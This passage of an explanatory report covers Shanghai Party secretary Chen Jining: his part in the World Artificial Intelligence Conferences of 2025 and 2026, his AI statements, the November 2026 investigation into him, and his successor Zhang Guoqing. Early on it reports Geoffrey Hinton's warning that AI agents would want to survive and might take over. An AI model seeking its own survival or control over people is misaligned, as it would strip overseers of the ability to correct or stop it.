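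Chen's best-documented contribution in 2025 was a meeting on 24 July, before WAIC opened, with a group of visiting experts that included Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern neural networks, and is one of the best-known people warning about AI. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city. He encouraged the experts to pool their knowledge through WAIC to develop a robust framework for governing AI and steering it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The visitors praised Shanghai's progress.

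In a much more pointed speech two days later, Hinton said that AI agents would want to survive and to achieve the goals people gave them, and warned that AI might take over, as Jin and Qian reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (2025). He may have raised this with Chen in private, but the city's short report of their meeting does not mention it.

Li Qiang opened the conference on 26 July. He said that countries urgently needed a consensus on how to balance AI's development against its security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He also announced the Chinese government's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, which China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) describes as part of an effort to make AI development more open and inclusive. This was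 a national initiative, and Chen's role in it, if any, is unknown. His part in the ceremony is also unknown, partly because pages about him were later removed from Shanghai's government websites.

That afternoon the conference held a full session on AI development and safety. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two other Turing Award winners attended, and Wu Wei, the executive vice-mayor, spoke for the city, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). At the session, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and its partners published a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The framework added sections on international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models to an industry pledge from December 2024. The academy said it would work on disclosure and testing with the companies that signed. The framework was the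 closest thing to a practical safety measure at that year's conference, and Chen is not known to have taken part in it.

Xi gave the keynote at the opening ceremony on 17 July 2026, and Chen presided. Presiding is an honour, but mostly involves opening the proceedings and introducing the speakers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports speeches by Xi, the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, but none by Chen. Cai Qi, Chen's former superior in Beijing, also attended.

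Xi devoted one of his four main points to risk. He called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, probably a reference to American export controls.

The conference drew more than 400,000 visitors and 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases, 25 percent more than in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Chen Jie, a vice-mayor, called it China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI.

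The main result was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, established in Shanghai by an agreement that 29 countries signed on 16 July, the eve of the conference. Xi presented it as an answer to the needs of developing countries, and in the same speech he promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. The organisation is less than five months old, so it is too early to judge what it can do. Becoming its home was a success for Shanghai, but the national government deserves most of the credit for founding it, because it proposed the organisation and brought in the other members.

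### Chen's statements and the national line

Chen's best-known phrases about AI came from his superiors. Li Qiang spoke of a "Shanghai Highland" with more international influence when he was the city's Party secretary, as the industry agency reported in *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021). When Chen described a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" direction to Hinton in July 2025, he was using Xi's wording from the Politburo session three months earlier. Balancing development and security is a standard formula in Chinese policy, and Chen used it in 2023 much as other officials did.

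Chinese officials normally repeat the leader's words, partly to show loyalty, so the phrases are poor evidence of what Chen himself thought about AI.

The parts specific to Shanghai were practical and mostly economic. He talked about chips, computing power, training data, places to test products and a city government that could change direction quickly. He also promoted WAIC as a place where foreign and Chinese experts could work on governance together. This fitted the city's interest in a successful conference and his wider job of keeping Shanghai open to foreigners.

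In his surviving statements, Chen did not name any specific risk from AI, such as job losses, misuse by criminals, or systems that escape human control. The closest he came to a safety measure was the list of standards, guidelines and norms in 2023. Li and Xi were more specific. Xi asked for early warning and emergency response, which Chen had studied in sewage works thirty years earlier, and Li mentioned employment and the law.

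As environment minister, Chen had discussed the causes of smog in detail and admitted his ministry's failings. He was less specific about AI, probably more because of his position than his knowledge. Pollution was his responsibility, and reporters questioned him about it at length. The national leadership set AI policy and usually announced it in Shanghai, where a Party secretary had little to gain from saying more than the premier or president standing next to him.

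## The investigation of November 2026

Chen last appeared in public as Party secretary on 19 November 2026. He visited the state-owned company COSCO Shipping to discuss expanding Shanghai's role as a shipping centre, according to Caixin Global's *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation* (2026).

Five days later, at about 7:30 p.m., Xinhua announced the investigation in a two-sentence English notice that gave no details beyond "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". That night the standing committee of Shanghai's Party committee endorsed the decision at an enlarged meeting, Radio Free Asia (2026) reported.

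The Party groups in the city's legislature, government and political advisory body soon did the same. Tsinghua deleted Chen from the list of former leaders on its website. The list now goes from his predecessor, Gu Binglin, to his successor, Qiu Yong. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that the university's environment school took down a photograph from his time as head of department.

On 7 December the Party leadership appointed Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Shanghai post. As of 8 December, the authorities had not announced any specific charge against Chen, his expulsion from the Party or a trial.

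### How an investigation works

The CCDI and the National Commission of Supervision share offices and staff, so one team can investigate both breaches of Party rules and suspected crimes. A case against a senior official normally goes through these steps:

1. Investigators check tips, financial records and statements from other suspects, usually in secret. If the suspect sits on the Politburo, the top leadership must approve a formal case.
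2. Once the case is open, investigators can hold the suspect in *liuzhi*, a form of custody outside the ordinary criminal system, without access to a lawyer. The law allows three months, which they can extend to six, and longer in the most serious cases.
3. The CCDI reports its findings and recommends a punishment, from a warning to expulsion. Expelling a member of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 full members that elects the Politburo, takes a two-thirds vote of that committee. The Politburo can act first and ask the committee to confirm the decision at its next meeting.
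4. If there is evidence of a crime, investigators pass the case to prosecutors, who bring charges in court.

The public usually learns of a case at the second step, and Chen's case has not publicly gone beyond it. Xinhua did not say whether he was in custody.

By the time an investigation is announced, the outcome is rarely in doubt. Investigators have already collected evidence, and the leaders who approved the case will also decide the punishment. Clearing the suspect would mean publicly admitting a mistake. Between 2013 and September 2022, the disciplinary bodies opened about 4.63 million cases and punished about 4.54 million people. Many received only a warning, but few formal cases ended without punishment. Chinese courts also convict well over 99 percent of defendants. For an official of Chen's rank, the announcement generally signals political downfall, according to The Straits Times'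 *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026).

For the same reason, the announcement reveals little about what Chen did. Outsiders would see much the same process whether he had taken large bribes or merely lost the leadership's trust.

The wording of the notice does not show what Chen Jining is suspected of either. The Straits Times calls the phrase a common euphemism for corruption, but Party discipline also covers loyalty, appointments and private conduct. Xinhua's *Shanghai vice mayor under investigation* (2026) used almost the same words in June about Chen Yujian, a much less senior official. *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) suggests that the notice about Chen Jining was short because the case is important, but the notice about Chen Yujian was just as short.

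### The fourth Politburo member to fall

Chen is the fourth of the 24 original members of the Politburo formed in 2022 to come under investigation, after He Weidong, Ma Xingrui and Zhang Youxia. He Weidong and Zhang were generals and vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Ma had been Party secretary of Xinjiang. The Party has expelled all three. Mingda Qiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the pattern of investigations "unprecedented" in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026).

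Chen is also the first serving Party secretary of Shanghai to come under investigation since Chen Liangyu in 2006. The earlier case concerned misuse of the city's social security fund and shows how long the later steps can take.

| | Chen Liangyu | Chen Jining |
|---|---|---|
| Case becomes public | September 2006 | 24 November 2026 |
| New Party secretary | March 2007 | 7 December 2026 |
| Expulsion and transfer to prosecutors | July 2007 | Not announced |
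| Sentence | April 2008, 18 years in prison | No trial announced |

At the same pace, the Party would expel Chen Jining in about September 2027, shortly before its next congress. It could do so sooner, since it took less than a year to expel Zhang Youxia.

Chen Jining's fall surprised most observers. Bishop writes that the rumours of the previous two weeks had been about another Politburo member, Yuan Jiajun, the Party secretary of Chongqing. There had been more warning before Chen Liangyu's fall in 2006. According to a Chatham House briefing, rumours about him had appeared in the Hong Kong press the year before, and a lower-ranking official, Qin Yu, lost his post first.

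### Possible explanations

Nobody outside the leadership is known to have reliable information about the cause. Bishop wrote on the day of the announcement, "We have no idea what got him in trouble." Tatlow and Feng also said they did not know, but set out several possibilities.

The official wording suggests that Chen was investigated for corruption, and this may be true. Tatlow and Feng argue that corruption is normal in a one-party system without outside checks, and that leaders use it to control officials. If they are right, investigators could probably find something against many people of Chen's rank, so corruption alone would not explain why they chose him or why they acted in November 2026.

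There is no public evidence of corruption by Chen himself. *上海書記陳吉寧落馬 政治局第4人遭整肅* (曾, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, mentions claims on overseas social media that he was involved in money laundering and in a struggle over Party appointments, but gives no evidence for either.

The case against the vice mayor, Chen Yujian, does not explain the investigation of Chen Jining, and nobody has publicly connected the two. Caixin Global (2026) reports that online whistleblowers accused the vice mayor in 2019 of ignoring warnings about Lianbi Financial, a scheme that had collapsed in 2018. This was long before Chen Jining came to Shanghai. The vice mayor was promoted in December 2023, when Chen Jining was Party secretary and would have had a say in it, which might raise questions about Chen Jining's judgement.

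Another explanation is that Chen Jining had lost his protector, Chen Xi, the former Tsinghua Party secretary at the centre of the "Tsinghua network". Chen Xi was Xi Jinping's classmate in the late 1970s and later ran the Party's Organization Department, which manages senior appointments.

The two Chens' careers overlapped for decades. Bo notes that Chen Xi was a graduate student at Tsinghua when Chen Jining arrived in 1981, and ran student affairs by 1986. Chen Xi was executive deputy Party secretary when Chen Jining returned from Britain in 1998. By 2015 he was in a position to help Chen Jining into the environment ministry. When Chen Jining received the Shanghai post, Kim's *'Xi Tsinghua University Network' Chen Jining Appointed Beijing Mayor* also described him as one of Xi's Tsinghua connections.

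Chen Xi had reached retirement age when he retired in the summer of 2026, but there were also questions about his political safety. Tatlow and Feng suggest that Chen Jining may then have lost his patron, or *kaoshan* (literally "a mountain to lean on"). The timing fits, since the investigation became public only months later. Losing a patron would explain why Chen Jining could be investigated, but not the motive for investigating him.

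The network may also have been looser than its name implies. Desmond Shum, who wrote *Red Roulette*, a memoir of business and politics in China, made this point before Chen fell. In comments reproduced by CCAS, an Indian research centre, he said that Tsinghua produces thousands of graduates a year and that attending the same university does not make people political allies. Li Ganjie, another Tsinghua graduate on the Politburo, is not among the four members who have fallen.

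The fall of one member does not prove that a whole network is collapsing. A Hoover Institution paper on Chen Liangyu's fall in 2006 found that almost all the other prominent members of his faction, the "Shanghai Gang", were still in power.

A third possibility is that Xi is preparing for the Party congress in autumn 2027, when many observers expect him to take a fourth term as general secretary. Tatlow and Feng ask whether he is removing people and networks that might challenge him. 曾 reports that some analysts also thought Chen's fall showed Xi was in no hurry to name an heir.

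This is plausible because the Shanghai post has often led to the Standing Committee. Sputnik (2026) reported that the meeting that endorsed the investigation also stressed absolute loyalty and political discipline, but officials use these phrases after almost every purge.

If Xi only wanted to keep Chen out of the succession, he could have left him off the Standing Committee in 2027 and avoided the embarrassment of purging a man he had promoted himself. Nobody has publicly questioned Chen's loyalty to the Party, but an investigation makes more sense if Xi had a stronger reason to distrust him, or if the CCDI had found something Xi was unwilling to ignore.

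Mao Shoulong, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, offered a more general explanation. He published an essay on Chen's fall on the Chinese platform WeChat, which soon blocked it for violating its rules. Cowhig (2026) published an English translation, made with ChatGPT, in *2026: Banned in Beijing*.

Mao argues that a scholar who enters politics must change how he uses the qualities that made him successful. His analytical ability, critical spirit and independence must be "re-encoded into signals recognizable to the political community". He also argues that where power has no external checks, an official's learning, reputation or past performance cannot replace institutional limits, because power tends to expand no matter who holds it or how educated they are.

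Tatlow and Feng take the essay to suggest that Chen may have been too expert and not "red" (politically committed) enough, which would mean that he failed to adapt to the system. The passages Cowhig highlights also make the point that expertise does not stop an official from abusing power. On that reading, Chen may have behaved as badly as the system allowed. Mao's argument is consistent with both readings, so it is of little help in finding out what happened.

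The argument about institutions is still reasonable. Chen had made a similar one as environment minister, when he objected to officials acting as both referee and player in environmental assessments. Cowhig guesses that censors disliked the essay because it blamed the system rather than an individual. The essay's removal shows that the subject was sensitive, but it does not show that Mao was right.

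These explanations are compatible. Investigators might have received a genuine complaint about Chen, Chen Xi might no longer have been able to protect him, and the approaching congress might have made Xi less tolerant. This account is plausible, but no evidence made public so far confirms any part of it.

### What people had predicted for him

In March 2015, a few days after Chen became environment minister, Bo forecast that Chen was on track to become a vice premier in 2018 and could join the Politburo in 2017. Bo cited Chen's qualifications, his connection to Xi through Chen Xi, his post at a ministry where success would make him popular, and his age, since older leaders were about to retire.

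Bo correctly predicted that Chen would rise, but not the route or the timing. Chen became Mayor of Beijing, reached the Politburo five years later than Bo had thought possible, and never became a vice premier.

Later forecasts predicted higher office for Chen. In February 2025 Felix listed him among the frontrunners to succeed Xi. It cited Wu Guoguang, a former adviser to Premier Zhao Ziyang, who pointed to Chen's scientific background and his link to Tsinghua, Xi's alma mater. Others expected Chen to join the Standing Committee in 2027. These forecasts were reasonable at the time, because Xi had promoted several people with similar careers. Tan observes that Chen's career had seemed to show what kind of leadership Xi wanted for China, and that Chen's fall puts this reading in doubt.

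Bo and Wu considered Chen's Tsinghua connection an advantage, but after November 2026 analysts used it to explain his fall. It could have both helped and hurt him, since a patron helps only while he has influence. An analyst would therefore need to know how secure the patron is, which is hard to judge from outside.

### Zhang Guoqing and the AI portfolio

Zhang Guoqing is 62, the same age as Chen, and joined the Politburo at the same time. He spent much of his early career in the state defence industry, including several years in Tehran for the arms maker Norinco, which he later ran. He was then mayor of Chongqing, mayor of Tianjin and Party secretary of Liaoning before becoming a vice premier in 2023. Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing* (2026) says he will hold the Shanghai post "concurrently", so he remains a vice premier.

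In 2006 the mayor of Shanghai filled in for almost six months before Xi arrived as Party secretary. This time the leadership named a successor in 13 days. AsiaOne's *China taps vice premier to lead Shanghai after shock purge* (2026) compares the appointment to Zhang Dejiang's, a vice premier who also took charge of Chongqing in March 2012 after the fall of its Party secretary, Bo Xilai. Zhang Dejiang joined the Standing Committee eight months later.

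The authorities have not named anyone specifically to take over Chen's AI duties. Most of those duties, including his part in hosting WAIC, came with his post, so they presumably pass to Zhang. Zhang has some relevant experience, because he oversees industry as vice premier and attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The city government and its agencies, now under Mayor Zhu Zhongming, issue the detailed plans.

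In his first speech to Shanghai's officials, on 7 December, Zhang told them to treat Chen's case as a warning. He also spoke of balancing development and security and of building Shanghai's "five centres", a standard list covering the economy, finance, trade, shipping and technological innovation. The Beijing News (2026) account of the speech does not mention AI.

Dan Wang, Eurasia Group's China director, told Reuters that Zhang's appointment showed a focus on "tech security and industrial policy" in Xi's next term. Her remark was not about the reasons for Chen's fall, and no known source links the investigation to his work on AI.
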